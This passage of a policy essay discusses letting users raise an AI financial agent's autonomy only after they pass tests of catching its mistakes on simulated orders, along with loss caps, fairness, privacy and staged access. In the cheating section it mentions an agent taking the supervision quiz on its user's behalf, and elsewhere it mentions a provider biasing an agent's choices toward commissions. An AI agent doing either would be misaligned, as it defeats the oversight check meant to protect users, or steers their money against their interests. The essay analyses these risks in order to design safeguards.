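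A more direct test would show users an agent's mistakes and count how many they catch. For example, a provider could present 20 simulated orders, six of them clearly wrong because they duplicate an earlier order, exceed the budget or include a product the user has ruled out. To pass, the user would have to refuse all six and approve nearly all the others, so a user who refused everything would fail.

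Suppose able users catch each bad order 90% of the time and other users catch each one 60% of the time, which is about the rate at which Yan's participants refused excess actions when they saw every action. Ignoring mistakes on good orders, 53% of able users would catch all six bad orders (0.9⁶), as would 5% of other users (0.6⁶). Of the 1,000 applicants, 106 able users and 37 others would pass, so 26% of those who passed would not be able users. With the same costs as before, the applicants as a group would be about $1,300 a year better off than if everyone stayed at the low level.

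This test would turn away nearly half of the able applicants. Applicants would also concentrate harder than usual because they would know it was a test. The provider could instead mix an occasional fake order into normal use and never carry it out, as long as it told users beforehand that it did this.

### Whether sophistication should limit autonomy

Gating autonomy by sophistication means letting users raise an agent's autonomy level only after they show that they can supervise it at that level. The rationale is that users differ, and a single cap low enough for a widower with memory loss would needlessly restrict an accountant who reads every request the agent makes. Letting users judge their own ability is risky, because someone who can't spot an agent's errors may see no reason to doubt their own supervision.

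However, a pass mark for financial knowledge would make access to agents unequal by design, and it could exclude the people who would gain most. A confident investor who already compares funds needs an agent less than someone whose savings earn almost no interest. Mills says £300 billion sits in low-interest accounts in Britain. He thinks agents could improve results for people with lower financial capability, but warns that unequal access to good AI tools could widen existing gaps.

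This is a good objection to denying people an agent, but a weaker one to limiting what the agent may do alone. Moving spare cash into an insured savings account carries little risk, so nobody should need to pass a test first. British regulators have accepted similar reasoning for human advice. The FCA and Financial Ombudsman Service's *Joint Statement on Limited Scope and Ongoing Advice* explains that a firm recommending a product can skip questions about the client's knowledge and experience if it has good grounds for thinking that the product is also meant for people who have never owned anything like it.

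Firms might also fall back on wealth because it is easy to verify, although it says little about skill. Wealth is more useful for deciding how large a cap should be. Even then, a cap based only on capacity for loss would be too generous to rich beginners, since 1% of the heir's $4 million is $40,000. A better rule would be:

Cap = the lower of what the user can afford to lose and the ceiling for the user's stage

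If the ceiling for beginners were $2,000, the heir's cap would be $2,000, and a saver who could afford to lose only $1,000 would have a cap of $1,000.

People will also try to cheat, as Robinhood's applicants could by changing their answers. An agent with a browser might take the quiz for its user, and would probably do well. Firms may also encourage people to seek a status that doesn't suit them. DLA Piper's *FCA consulting on strengthening client categorisation rules* (2026) reports that the FCA wants to stop firms from offering clients incentives to become professional clients and from presenting that as a higher status. An app that congratulated users on reaching "Level 3" could encourage them in the same way.

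Providers can make cheating harder by changing the simulated orders each time and recording earlier attempts. They can also use a cap to reduce the losses cheating causes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, the cap reduces a novice's annual loss at the high level from $50 to $20 and costs each experienced user $10 in blocked trades. The single quiz would still not be worth using, but it would leave the 1,000 applicants $1,600 a year worse off in total instead of $7,200.

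Users' privacy is harder to protect if the provider assesses them by watching how they supervise an agent. The records might reveal poor reading or early signs of memory loss, and a disloyal provider could use them to identify the users least likely to notice that a commission has influenced the agent's choice. A short test with simulated orders requires much less data. The provider could keep only the result and its date, bar its ranking and marketing systems from using them, and let anyone who refuses the test stay at the starting level.

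Staged access would put these replies into practice. Before the saver takes any test, the agent could buy short-term bond funds without asking, up to the limit already suggested of $1,000 a month. If the saver then caught the errors in a set of simulated orders and answered questions about share funds, the agent could buy share funds without asking too. A year without a loss shouldn't be enough to move up a stage, because rare errors may not have happened yet.

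Users should also be able to move down a stage. The FCA's proposals for professional clients would require a firm to reassess someone when it has reason to suspect they no longer qualify, for example after two years without contact. An agent's provider would need to act sooner, perhaps after the saver had missed several fake orders or ignored the agent for three months. If the saver moved up instead, the monthly cap would stay at $1,000, because supervising an agent well doesn't increase what a person can afford to lose.
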